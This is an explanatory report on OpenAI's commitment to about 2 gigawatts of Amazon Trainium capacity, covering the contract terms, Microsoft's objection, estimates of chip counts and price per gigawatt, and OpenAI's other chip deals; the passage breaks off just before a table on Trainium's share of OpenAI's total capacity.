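# OpenAI's commitment to 2 gigawatts of Amazon Trainium capacity

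## What OpenAI and Amazon agreed

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, committed to use about 2 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing business that rents out computers in Amazon's data centers. The capacity is built on Trainium, a family of AI chips that Amazon designs. The commitment is part of a $100 billion, eight-year expansion of OpenAI's contract with AWS, whose sales were running at $184 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Amazon agreed on the same day to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and by August it had invested the full amount for a stake of about 5%, according to *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026).

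### The computing that OpenAI is renting

Large AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic these models need. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Amazon's alternative is Trainium, which its chip group, Annapurna, develops. Trainium is custom silicon, meaning chips that a company designs for its own data centers instead of buying them from a chip vendor. So far customers have rented Trainium through AWS. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon will start selling the third generation, Trainium3, to outside buyers in 2027. OpenAI is renting, so AWS keeps the chips and OpenAI pays to run its models on them.

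AI companies need accelerators for training and inference. Training produces a model, and a developer does it before the model earns anything. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, so its cost grows with use. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected the costs of the largest model makers, including OpenAI, to shift from a mix of training and inference to mostly inference. Jassy was also promoting Trainium as the low-cost chip for that shift. Despite its name, Trainium handles both training and inference.

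A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. In computing, it measures the electric power that equipment can draw and doesn't specify the number of chips. Buyers and sellers use this unit because chips need a building that can power and cool them, and a grid connection can take years to arrange. Accelerator designs also change quickly, so a customer signing for eight years would struggle to specify a number of chips, some of which nobody has made yet. Amazon also measures its own growth in gigawatts. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* reported in late 2025 that AWS had added more than 3.8 gigawatts in twelve months and planned to double its capacity by the end of 2027.

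The 2-gigawatt Trainium commitment is a fifth the size of the 10-gigawatt campus that OpenAI leased in August 2026 from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). It is more than four times the size of OpenAI's November deal for 457 megawatts (0.457 gigawatts) of capacity on AMD chips for six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

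### From Nvidia chips to Trainium

The February agreement enlarged a contract that was less than four months old. On 3 November 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would spend $38 billion with AWS over seven years in return for access to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GB200 and GB300 GPUs, with the ability to expand to tens of millions of CPUs. The announcement did not include Trainium. OpenAI would start using AWS computers immediately, and the companies aimed to have all the capacity in place before the end of 2026, with room to add more in 2027 and later. They expected to use it for everything from answering ChatGPT users to training new models.

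The later agreement centers on Trainium. OpenAI (2026) said it was expanding the $38 billion agreement "by $100 billion over 8 years", for a total of $138 billion. The two sets of terms compare as follows.

| | November 2025 contract | February 2026 expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $38 billion | A further $100 billion |
| Term | Seven years | Eight years |
| Chips | Nvidia GB200 and GB300, plus CPUs | Trainium3 and Trainium4 (no others named) |
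| Size | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs | About 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity |
| Timing | All capacity by the end of 2026 (target) | Trainium capacity starts to build up in 2027 |
| Uses | ChatGPT inference, training of new models, other work | Stateful Runtime Environment, Frontier, "other advanced workloads" |

OpenAI wrote in the February terms that the $100 billion expansion "includes" the Trainium commitment. Neither company said that the whole sum is for Trainium, and some of it could pay for Nvidia chips, CPUs, storage or networking. Dividing $100 billion by 2 gigawatts therefore gives at most a ceiling on what OpenAI is paying for each gigawatt of Trainium. Jassy has not broken down the sum either. In a defense of Amazon's plan to invest about $200 billion in 2026, published by Amazon, he cited a single OpenAI commitment of more than $100 billion.

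The commitment covers Trainium3 chips, which were already in use by early 2026, and the next generation, Trainium4, with deliveries expected to begin in 2027. OpenAI said Trainium4 would offer much more computing power in FP4, a low-precision format that stores each number in four bits, along with more and faster high-bandwidth memory. This memory is stacked beside the accelerator and often limits how quickly the chip can run a large model.

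In February the companies gave no date for the first Trainium capacity. Two months later, Amazon (2026) said in its first-quarter results that the 2 gigawatts "begins ramping in 2027". On a plain reading, OpenAI gets none of the committed capacity in 2026, even though other AWS customers were already using Trainium3 at the time of the results. The companies have not said publicly when the eight years start. If they start from the announcement, they end in early 2034, with little or no Trainium capacity in service during the first year.

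In Amazon's own version of the February announcement, Jassy welcomed OpenAI's decision to "go big on our custom AI silicon". The announcement also included a warning to investors that results could differ materially from plans, including those for the capacity, performance and delivery dates of Trainium chips. Listed companies attach such warnings to most announcements of this kind, so this one is weak evidence of trouble, but it does confirm that the delivery dates are Amazon's expectations.

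### What the capacity is for

OpenAI said the Trainium capacity would support demand for two products, the Stateful Runtime Environment and Frontier. Both involve AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps using other software.

Developers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their program send a request and get an answer. A stateless API treats each request as new, which is enough for a single question but awkward for a longer job. For example, a company's refund agent might have to look up an order in one system, ask a manager for approval, wait until the next day, and then issue the payment in another system. With a stateless API, the company's developers must write the software that stores what has happened so far, sends it to the model with each request, calls the right tools, handles errors and resumes the job after the wait.

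The Stateful Runtime Environment is meant to take over that work. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a "working context" that passes from step to step and holds the agent's memory, the state of its tools and workflow, and the limits on what it may do. The environment runs inside the customer's own AWS environment and is offered through Bedrock, the AWS service that provides AI models from several companies. The finished product is called Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)* says the product combines OpenAI's models with the software that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and with AgentCore, an AWS platform for running agents. Each agent has its own AWS identity and permissions, so a company can restrict which data and systems the agent can access.

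Frontier is a broader platform that lets companies build, deploy and manage teams of agents across their business systems, with shared context and central controls. Companies that use it don't have to run the underlying computers. Under the February agreement, AWS became Frontier's exclusive third-party cloud distributor, though OpenAI can still sell it directly.

Both products would use Trainium mainly for inference, and long-running agents could use a great deal of it. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of AWS, told Haranas (2026), in *AWS, OpenAI Building AI Agents That Run For Years With ‘Elastic Pricing’*, to expect agents that run "for hours, days, weeks, years", perhaps one for every employee, customer or transaction. But Wood works for the seller and also expects each agent to cost very little to run, so the forecast is weaker evidence of high total demand than it first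 seems.

OpenAI is probably free to use the chips for more than the two products, because "other advanced workloads" would cover almost anything, including ChatGPT or the training of new models. Amazon's April description mentioned neither product and said only that the capacity would power OpenAI's "frontier models and advanced workloads". "Frontier" has its ordinary industry meaning here, the most capable models of the day.

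### Microsoft's objection

Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI and its longest-standing cloud supplier, believed that the February agreement broke a contract. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against both OpenAI and Amazon. According to Techzine's summary of the report, Microsoft held that all access to OpenAI's models had to go through its own cloud, Azure, and that selling Frontier through AWS would violate this requirement. A person familiar with Microsoft's thinking told the newspaper, "We know our contract," and threatened a lawsuit if the other side breached it.

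On the record, Microsoft pointed to a recent joint statement with OpenAI that "Azure remains the exclusive cloud provider of stateless OpenAI APIs", which Carey (2026) quoted in *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal*. The word "stateless" helps explain why TechSpot placed the Stateful Runtime Environment at the center of the dispute. If a service that keeps an agent's memory and tools is a different product from a stateless API, AWS could offer it without infringing Microsoft's rights. But such a service still has to call an OpenAI model at every step, and Microsoft could argue that it had the exclusive right to host each call, though no court had to decide between these readings.

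Microsoft reportedly objected to AWS selling OpenAI's products, which was separate from OpenAI's use of Amazon's chips. OpenAI had been renting Nvidia GPUs from AWS since November. But a win for Microsoft could have removed the two products that OpenAI had given as its reason for the Trainium capacity.

OpenAI and Microsoft settled the matter by amending their contract. The amendment, announced on 27 April 2026, lets OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new products go to Azure first unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also stops paying OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026)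 noted that Microsoft had never taken legal action, and read the amendment as official approval of cloud deals that OpenAI had already made with AWS and Google.

### What has launched

The first products arrived on Bedrock on 28 April, a day after the amendment. OpenAI released its models, along with Codex and Managed Agents, in limited preview, a trial stage open to selected customers (OpenAI, 2026). AWS customers had been able to use OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download, since 2025, but not its best models.

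Amazon (2026) records a rollout of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex in June, followed by general availability of the GPT-5.6 family on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra on 8 September. The committed Trainium capacity only starts to build up in 2027, so AWS must be serving these models from other capacity for now. On 1 December OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than those of any other provider. It gave no figures, and usage that starts from zero can grow very fast and still be small.

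The Stateful Runtime Environment has taken longer. In February the companies expected to launch it within "the next few months", and the limited preview in April technically met that schedule. By 1 December Managed Agents was in public preview, which any customer can try, but was not generally available.

Frontier was not among the April launches, and Amazon's log, which runs to September, has no entry for it. In November, OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of its chatbot, through AWS's online marketplace, but it is unclear whether AWS customers can buy Frontier there yet.

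The Trainium commitment seems to have stayed the same throughout, as neither company appears to have announced a change to the 2 gigawatts, the $100 billion or the eight years by early December 2026.

### What the companies have not disclosed

The public terms leave out most of what an outsider would need to value the deal. Amazon has said what year the capacity will start to build up, but not how fast it will grow or when it will reach 2 gigawatts. Reaching full capacity in 2028 rather than 2032 would greatly change OpenAI's costs and the number of chips Amazon has to make each year. The split between Trainium3 and Trainium4 is also private, and it matters because Trainium4 should do more work for the same power.

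OpenAI and Amazon have not disclosed the price, the sites, or what OpenAI would owe if it used less capacity than it promised. Cloud contracts of this size often require the customer to pay for a minimum amount of computing even if it uses less. Jassy's remark that customer commitments make Amazon's investment "predictable" is consistent with such a requirement but does not confirm it. Whether the contract includes one determines how much of the risk OpenAI carries if demand for its agents is lower than expected.

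The companies have not said whether the 2 gigawatts counts only the computing equipment or the whole data center, which also uses power for cooling and networking and loses some in its electrical equipment. When Jassy discusses Amazon's capacity in general, he includes power, data centers and chips, which suggests but doesn't establish that the contract counts whole buildings. If cooling and other overheads added a fifth to the equipment's power draw, for example, 2 gigawatts for whole buildings would leave about 1.7 gigawatts for computing, while 2 gigawatts of computing equipment would require sites that can draw about 2.4 gigawatts.

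## What two gigawatts amounts to in chips and money

Two gigawatts would probably run a little over a million Trainium3 chips, though anywhere from 0.8 million to 1.9 million is plausible. If OpenAI spent the whole $100 billion on Trainium capacity, it would pay roughly $6 billion to $9 billion per gigawatt per year. These are estimates, because the companies have published neither a chip count nor a price.

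### How much power a Trainium3 chip draws

Amazon does not appear to have published a power rating for Trainium3. A comparison table in 3DTested's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* lists 1,400 watts for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPU and a question mark for Amazon's chips.

The previous generation, Trainium2, draws about 500 watts per chip, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. That is a reasonable lower limit for Trainium3. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reports that Amazon's engineers doubled the chip's speed in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits, within the same power budget. But Trainium3 also has 70% more memory bandwidth than Trainium2 and twice the bandwidth between chips, which probably increase its power draw.

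Press reports have tended to use a higher figure, 1,000 watts or more. It comes from a 2024 interview with Prasad Kalyanaraman, the AWS vice president in charge of infrastructure, in Fierce Network's *AWS is developing a new high-power AI chip*. Kalyanaraman gave no wattage for the chips. According to Data Center Dynamics' *AWS Trainium3 chips likely to consume 1kW of power*, he said that the next Trainium chips would need liquid cooling, and that chips need it once they go above 1,000 watts. Amazon then designed both air-cooled and liquid-cooled Trainium3 servers. Patel and colleagues found that the two draw similar power per chip, and expected most of the Trainium3 chips deployed in 2026 to go into the air-cooled version. The need for liquid cooling is therefore now weak evidence of the wattage, and 1,000 watts looks more like an upper limit.

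Amazon's performance claims give a figure in between. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) says that a server with 144 Trainium3 chips has up to 4.4 times the computing performance of a Trainium2 server with 64 chips, which is up to about 1.96 times the performance per chip. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI* puts the improvement in energy efficiency at 40%. Together, these figures imply that a Trainium3 chip would draw about 1.4 times the power of a Trainium2 chip, or about 700 watts.

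This estimate is uncertain because Amazon also claims in its announcement that the servers are four times as energy efficient as Trainium2 servers. Using that figure in the same calculation gives about 245 watts per chip, half of what Trainium2 draws, which is hard to believe for a faster chip with more memory. Amazon more likely measured the fourfold gain on a particular workload, where better memory and networking also help. The calculations below use 700 watts per chip, with 500 and 1,000 watts as the lower and upper bounds.

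### From one chip to 2 gigawatts

The chips need a lot of other equipment. According to Patel and colleagues, the 144-chip server fills two racks and also contains 36 CPUs, 20 trays of switches, network cards and local storage. The chips are still the largest part of its power budget. Outside the server, more network switches and cooling also use power, and some is lost in the electrical equipment.

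Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, allows for all of this by multiplying a chip's rated power by 2.5. At 700 watts per chip, each Trainium3 would need 1.75 kilowatts. The chips in a 144-chip server would draw about 100 kilowatts, and the whole server plus its share of the facility's overhead would draw about 250 kilowatts. Two gigawatts would be enough for around 8,000 such servers, or 1.1 million chips.

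Epoch AI derived the multiplier from Nvidia's GB200 servers, so it could be too high or too low for Trainium. Amazon cools many of its data centers with outside air, which saves power and lowers the multiplier. But CPUs and switches need a fixed amount of power, which is proportionally larger for a 700-watt chip than for a higher-wattage one, and this raises the multiplier.

The chip count would be higher if the contract's two gigawatts cover only computing equipment and not whole buildings. Patel and colleagues estimate that the peak power of an air-cooled facility like Amazon's is about 1.2 times that of the equipment inside, so two gigawatts would power about a fifth more chips.

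| Power of one Trainium3 chip | Chips, if 2 GW covers the whole facility | Chips, if 2 GW covers computing equipment only |
|---|---|---|
| 500 watts | 1.6 million | 1.9 million |
| 700 watts | 1.1 million | 1.4 million |
| 1,000 watts | 0.8 million | 1.0 million |

A common shortcut is to assume 1.5 kilowatts per installed chip, which gives 1.3 million chips. Assuming 1 kilowatt gives 2 million, but leaves almost no room for overheads unless the chip draws less than 500 watts.

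Part of the capacity will be Trainium4, which makes the final chip count harder to predict. NAND Research's *AWS Releases Trainium3, Teases Trainium4* reports targets of six times Trainium3's performance in FP4 and three times in FP8, with four times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory, but gives no power figure. Trainium4 will probably draw more power, since it has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory and Trainium3 has four. If it draws twice as much and OpenAI takes a gigawatt of each generation, the total would fall to about 860,000 chips, a quarter fewer than with Trainium3 alone, but their combined FP8 performance would be a quarter higher.

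### Compared with the chips Amazon has already deployed

TechCrunch toured Amazon's Trainium lab in March 2026 and reported that 1.4 million Trainium chips had been deployed "across all three generations" (reposted by PoweredbyAI as *An exclusive tour of Amazon's Trainium lab*). But in its February earnings release, quoted in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Amazon said it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, with no mention of the other generations. The earnings release is the better source because it is Amazon's own statement to investors. Its figure means that the total across all generations was higher than 1.4 million, although the older chips are much less powerful and Trainium3 had only just launched.

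OpenAI's two gigawatts would therefore power somewhat fewer chips than Amazon's Trainium2 fleet had at the start of 2026, but the chips would be newer. In the 8-bit format FP8, 1.1 million Trainium3 chips have about 1.6 times the performance of that fleet. In BF16, an older 16-bit format that many developers still use for training, Trainium3 is no faster than Trainium2, so OpenAI's chips would have about 80% of the fleet's performance.

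Epoch AI counts one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, as about 1.5 Trainium2 chips. On that basis, the 2 gigawatts would be equivalent to around 1.5 million H100s in 8-bit arithmetic.

Amazon could deliver this many chips in about a year at its recent pace, if it had no other customers. In the twelve months to its April 2026 results, it took delivery of more than 2.1 million AI chips, over half of them Trainium. By October it was installing an AI chip of some kind every 14 seconds, Jassy told investors on a call reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). But the largest of its other customers, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has committed to use up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium, according to *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies* (Schultz).

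### The price of a gigawatt for a year

The simplest price estimate spreads the $100 billion evenly. Two gigawatts for eight years is 16 gigawatt-years, so each gigawatt-year costs $6.25 billion, or $6.25 per watt per year. A Trainium3 chip that takes up 1.75 kilowatts would then cost OpenAI about $10,900 a year, or $1.25 an hour. With the 1.5-kilowatt shortcut, the hourly price is $1.07. This rent covers the chip, electricity, buildings and networking. The chip is a fairly small part of the cost. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that each Trainium2 chip cost Amazon about $4,000.

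But OpenAI won't have all 2 gigawatts on the first day. If capacity grows evenly from zero to 2 gigawatts over three years, it averages 1 gigawatt and delivers 3 gigawatt-years. The remaining five years add 10, for a total of 13, which raises the price to $7.7 billion per gigawatt-year. If the eight years began in February 2026 but the build-up starts a year later, OpenAI loses another 2 gigawatt-years and pays $9.1 billion for each of the 11 it receives.

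The price falls if some of the $100 billion goes to other AWS services. Some of it probably does, because OpenAI's agent products need plenty of ordinary computing alongside the accelerators. The table shows the price per gigawatt-year if all, three quarters or half of the money goes to Trainium. The hourly price assumes that all of it goes to Trainium and that each chip uses 1.75 kilowatts.

| How capacity arrives | Gigawatt-years | Trainium takes $100 billion | Trainium takes $75 billion | Trainium takes $50 billion | Price per chip-hour (at $100 billion) |
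|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2 GW from the first day | 16 | $6.3 billion | $4.7 billion | $3.1 billion | $1.25 |
| Even build-up over three years | 13 | $7.7 billion | $5.8 billion | $3.8 billion | $1.54 |
| Same build-up, starting a year late | 11 | $9.1 billion | $6.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $1.82 |

The two effects could roughly cancel out, so the simple estimate is reasonable to use even though both of its assumptions are probably wrong. In the slowest case, OpenAI would have to spend about $31 billion on other services to bring the Trainium price back to $6.25 billion per gigawatt-year.

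### How the price compares with other contracts

Few computing contracts have both a public price and a public size in watts, and OpenAI's often lack one or the other. Its November 2025 agreement with AWS has a price but no power figure. Dina (2026) noted in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* that neither OpenAI nor TensorWave, the supplier, gave a value for that contract.

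In September 2025 OpenAI valued its partnership with Oracle at more than $300 billion over five years, for up to 4.5 gigawatts. Spread evenly, that is about $13.3 billion per gigawatt-year, more than twice the simple Trainium price. Oracle's first site for OpenAI, in Abilene, Texas, uses Nvidia chips.

A smaller contract allows a cleaner comparison. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay IREN, a data center company, $9.7 billion over five years for Nvidia GB300 systems. IREN said the buildings housing them would support 200 megawatts of computing equipment. The contract price works out to $9.7 billion per gigawatt-year, so the simple Trainium price is about a third lower.

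The discount may be smaller than this. IREN's 200 megawatts excludes cooling, and if Amazon's 2 gigawatts includes it, the comparable Nvidia price falls to about $8.1 billion. If the capacity is built up over three years, OpenAI would be paying $7.7 billion for Trainium, only slightly less. OpenAI also signed for eight years and Microsoft for five, and a supplier can usually accept less per year from a customer who stays longer. But any money OpenAI spends on other AWS services makes the Trainium capacity cheaper. Trainium is probably cheaper per watt than Nvidia capacity, but the public figures aren't enough to work out by how much.

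### Why one gigawatt is not equal to another

A lower price per watt helps only if the chips do enough work with each watt. Schultz, writing for Amazon, says that Trainium3 produces over five times as many output tokens (the units of text a model writes, often parts of words) per megawatt as Trainium2. This is the seller's own claim, but even a much smaller gain would mean that two gigawatts of Trainium3 can do much more work than two gigawatts of Trainium2.

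How Trainium3 compares with Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra depends on the type of arithmetic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*, a single Trainium3 has about half the FP8 performance of a Blackwell Ultra, but Amazon's 144-chip server slightly outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip one. If Trainium3 draws 700 watts, half of Blackwell Ultra's 1,400, and the overheads are proportionally the same, a gigawatt can run twice as many Trainium3 chips as Blackwell Ultras. The last column of the table uses these assumptions and 3DTested's list of chip specifications. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.

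| | One Trainium3 chip | One Blackwell Ultra chip | 1 GW of Trainium3 relative to 1 GW of Blackwell Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 performance | 2.5 petaflops | 5 petaflops | 1.0 |
| FP4 performance | 2.5 petaflops | 15 petaflops | 0.3 |
| BF16 performance | 0.67 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops | 0.5 |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 1.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.9 TB per second | 8 TB per second | 1.2 |

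The numbers in the last column fall by 30% if Trainium3 draws 1,000 watts and rise by 40% if it draws 500. They are also theoretical maximum speeds, which real workloads rarely reach.

At the IREN price, OpenAI would pay about half as much for memory bandwidth on Trainium3 as on Nvidia chips, and about twice as much for FP4 arithmetic. Bandwidth may matter more for inference, which OpenAI's agent products mostly need, because producing each new token involves reading much of the model from memory. Patel and colleagues point out that a developer can store a model's numbers in four bits and calculate with them in eight, which halves the data the chip has to read and makes up for some of the weakness in FP4.

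FP4 matters more when calculation speed is the bottleneck, as it is when a model reads a long prompt. Trainium3 gains nothing from it in such work because it runs FP4 no faster than FP8. Trainium4 should largely fix this, with six times Trainium3's FP4 performance. That would be about 15 petaflops, the same as one Blackwell Ultra chip, although by 2027 Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, will be the fairer comparison.

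## OpenAI's case: more computing and less reliance on Nvidia

OpenAI has four reasons for using Trainium. The contract reserves computing capacity years in advance, should lower the cost of running models, gives OpenAI another supplier to compete with Nvidia, and puts capacity in the cloud where many business customers already keep their data. But Trainium makes up only about 6% of all the capacity OpenAI has announced, and about 11% of the part that doesn't use Nvidia chips. Its share of the capacity likely to arrive first is larger, perhaps 10% to 20%.

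### Reserving capacity in a shortage

OpenAI has less computing power than it wants. "Right now we have to make hard decisions on what models we actually train," its president, Greg Brockman, told a roundtable in 2026, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. He doubted the shortage would ease soon.

OpenAI told investors in April that it plans to have 30 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030 (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). By its own count, it had about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, so it would have to add around 5.6 gigawatts a year. The 2-gigawatt Trainium commitment is slightly larger than OpenAI's entire 2025 capacity, but it covers only about four months of growth at that rate.

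Data centers and grid connections take years to build, so a customer that waits until it needs capacity may not find any. The research firm BloombergNEF forecasts that US electricity supply will fall 19 gigawatts short of demand by 2035, even if data centers run their own gas generators. OpenAI said in its February announcement that the deal "secures long-term capacity", which in practice means a reserved place in Amazon's construction plans.

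Renting also spares OpenAI from raising the money to build. The company expects to pay at least $30 billion for a 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia before it buys any chips, or more than $9 billion per gigawatt. Parekh's rule of thumb is that a finished gigawatt, including chips, costs $50 billion or more. At that price, 2 gigawatts would cost at least $100 billion up front, as much as OpenAI has agreed to pay AWS over eight years. Amazon should pay less because it designs its own chips, but it has to find the money first. Avoiding that upfront cost matters to OpenAI because its revenue was running at just over $40 billion a year in July 2026 and it expects to spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030.

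The timing weakens the argument a little, because the first Trainium capacity arrives in 2027, too late for the shortage Brockman described in 2026. And if computing becomes plentiful before the contract ends, OpenAI could be paying more than the market price. But OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), argues in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that cheaper AI makes more uses worthwhile and so raises total demand, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. That has been true of AI so far, but OpenAI's spending plan depends on it staying true into the 2030s.

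### Lower costs and bargaining power

OpenAI said that the agreement "lowers the cost and improves the efficiency of producing intelligence at scale", but gave no figures. It was interested in cheaper inference before the deal. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said in *Inside OpenAI's First Chip* (Lorica, 2026) that Brockman and Sam Altman, the chief executive, had talked to many chip startups about lowering the cost of computing before deciding to design their own chip.

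Friar's version of the cost argument requires Trainium to be the better choice only for some work. OpenAI uses "premium systems where capability matters most" and cheaper ones where scale and cost matter more. Training a new frontier model might need the fastest chips, but an agent that reconciles a company's invoices overnight can run on slower ones if each invoice costs less to process. Whether Trainium does such work for less depends on its measured performance.

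Friar also says that having several suppliers lets OpenAI "maintain pricing discipline as market conditions change". OpenAI would have to accept Nvidia's price or go without chips if its models ran only on Nvidia hardware. Models that also run well on Trainium would let OpenAI place its next order elsewhere, which Nvidia would have to consider when setting prices.

There is some evidence that having an alternative to Nvidia lowers OpenAI's costs. SemiAnalysis argued in November 2025 that OpenAI had already saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips because it could credibly threaten to buy Google's, even though it hadn't deployed any Google chips. This is an outside estimate, and SemiAnalysis thought Nvidia preferred investing in its customers to cutting its prices. The saving would therefore come through Nvidia's investment rather than lower chip prices, and it is hard to tell how much of that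 investment resulted from OpenAI's threat and how much from Nvidia's other reasons for investing.

OpenAI gains leverage by showing that its models run well on Trainium in daily use, because that makes a larger second order believable. It can't show this at full scale until the committed capacity arrives. The 2 gigawatts give OpenAI little leverage on their own, because it has already promised to use them.

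OpenAI also becomes more dependent on Amazon. It can rent Nvidia GPUs from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and AWS, and make them compete for its business, but it can rent Trainium only from AWS. Voltgrid News' *Amazon Reportedly Tests Trainium Outside AWS, Sales From Late 2027* (2026) reports that Amazon is testing the chips in other companies' data centers but has named no customer or price. If OpenAI is unhappy with AWS in 2029, it can move its Trainium software only to a cloud that has bought the chips by then.

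### Computing close to Amazon's customers

OpenAI's announcement describes the Trainium capacity as a way "to power growing Amazon customer demand". An agent that works for a company repeatedly reads the company's files and databases, which many companies keep on AWS. If the model runs in another cloud, data has to move between the two, which takes time and often incurs a transfer fee. The delay is usually tolerable, since an agent that makes 200 trips at 50 milliseconds each loses 10 seconds. Security is probably the bigger obstacle, because a bank or hospital may have to approve every outside system that handles its records.

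The trade press has mostly accepted this reasoning. Data Center Frontier's *OpenAI and the Rise of the Multi-Cloud AI Factory* (2026) describes the AWS deal as giving OpenAI more computing, an alternative to Nvidia's chips, and more choice about where to run large workloads.

But being close to customers is a reason to use AWS in general, since AWS also has Nvidia GPUs and already serves OpenAI's models without the committed Trainium capacity. The case for Trainium therefore depends on cost and supply.

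### OpenAI's other chip commitments

OpenAI has announced deals with many suppliers, and adding them up gives a misleading total. Some are contracts, but others are letters of intent, which record a plan and usually aren't binding, or term sheets, which list the main terms of a contract the companies have yet to sign. Some deals also overlap, because several cover buildings that will hold chips from another deal.

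In September, OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. More specific arrangements seem to have replaced the letter. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on the same day as the Trainium commitment, lists 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia and 2 gigawatts for training on Vera Rubin systems. OpenAI did not say whether these 5 gigawatts count toward the original 10.

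In August, OpenAI leased its largest Nvidia site, the SB Energy campus in Ohio, for 20 years. The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028, and Deutscher reports that construction will run through 2032. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* that Nvidia will be the only chip supplier. The usual figure of 10 gigawatts refers to the new power supply that will serve the site. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, puts the campus at 8 gigawatts, which is probably its computing capacity.

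AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreed in October 2025 to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of GPUs in phases. TrendForce (2025) reported that the first gigawatt, on AMD's MI450 chips, would start in late 2026. Before the deal, OpenAI had used AMD chips only "on a limited basis", and AMD had about 5% of the accelerator market, according to *OpenAI's latest multi-billion-dollar chip deal would give it six gigawatts*. Dina reports that TensorWave's 457 megawatts are part of this agreement, with the first capacity due in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028.

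OpenAI is developing its own chips with Broadcom, which helps other companies turn chip designs into products. In October 2025 the two companies announced a term sheet for 10 gigawatts of accelerators, and The Decoder reported that installation should finish by the end of 2029. OpenAI unveiled the first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. According to *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026), deployment should start by the end of 2026 with partners such as Microsoft.

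OpenAI also has a smaller deal with Cerebras, which makes a chip the size of a dinner plate for very fast responses. Cerebras agreed in January 2026 to provide 750 megawatts in stages through 2028. Friar did not include Google's accelerators, called TPUs, in the portfolio she described in August. OpenAI said in mid-2025 that it was testing some TPUs but had no plans to use them at scale.

The last column of the table shows how much of each deal to count, so that no chip appears twice.

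| Chips | Announced size | Timing | Status in early December 2026 | Count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, September 2025 plan | At least 10 GW | First gigawatt due in second half of 2026 | Letter of intent, apparently replaced | 0 |
| Nvidia, February 2026 | 5 GW | No dates given | OpenAI calls the inference part secured; contract terms not public | 5 GW |
| Nvidia, Ohio campus | About 8 GW of computing | 2028 to 2032 | Signed lease for the site, with Nvidia as sole chip supplier | 8 GW |
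| AMD | 6 GW | From late 2026, in phases | Signed agreement | 6 GW |
| AMD, through TensorWave | 0.457 GW | 2027 to early 2028 | Signed contract | 0 (part of AMD's 6 GW) |
| OpenAI's own chip, with Broadcom | 10 GW | Late 2026 to end of 2029 | Term sheet for the full amount; first chip working | 10 GW |
| Amazon Trainium | 2 GW | From 2027 | Signed commitment | 2 GW |
| Cerebras | 0.75 GW | Through 2028 | Signed contract | 0.75 GW |
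| Google TPU | None | None | Early tests in 2025, no known order | 0 |

The table leaves out contracts that mainly provide buildings or cloud services, because their chips may already be counted. CIO Dive lists 4.5 gigawatts from Oracle and $22.4 billion of capacity from CoreWeave, but both run largely on Nvidia chips, and some of the 5 gigawatts announced in February may be in their data centers. The Georgia site will also need chips, and OpenAI could use AMD's or its own there. Adding every announced figure, including Oracle's and Georgia's, gives about 52 gigawatts. Counting each chip once gives just under 32, which is much closer to OpenAI's target of 30 gigawatts by 2030.

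### How much of the total is Trainium

Trainium's share depends mainly on how many of the larger plans are carried out. The first row below counts only the first gigawatt from AMD and from OpenAI's own chip, and leaves out Ohio. The second counts the signed agreements at full size, including Nvidia's February capacity, and the third adds all 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's own chip.

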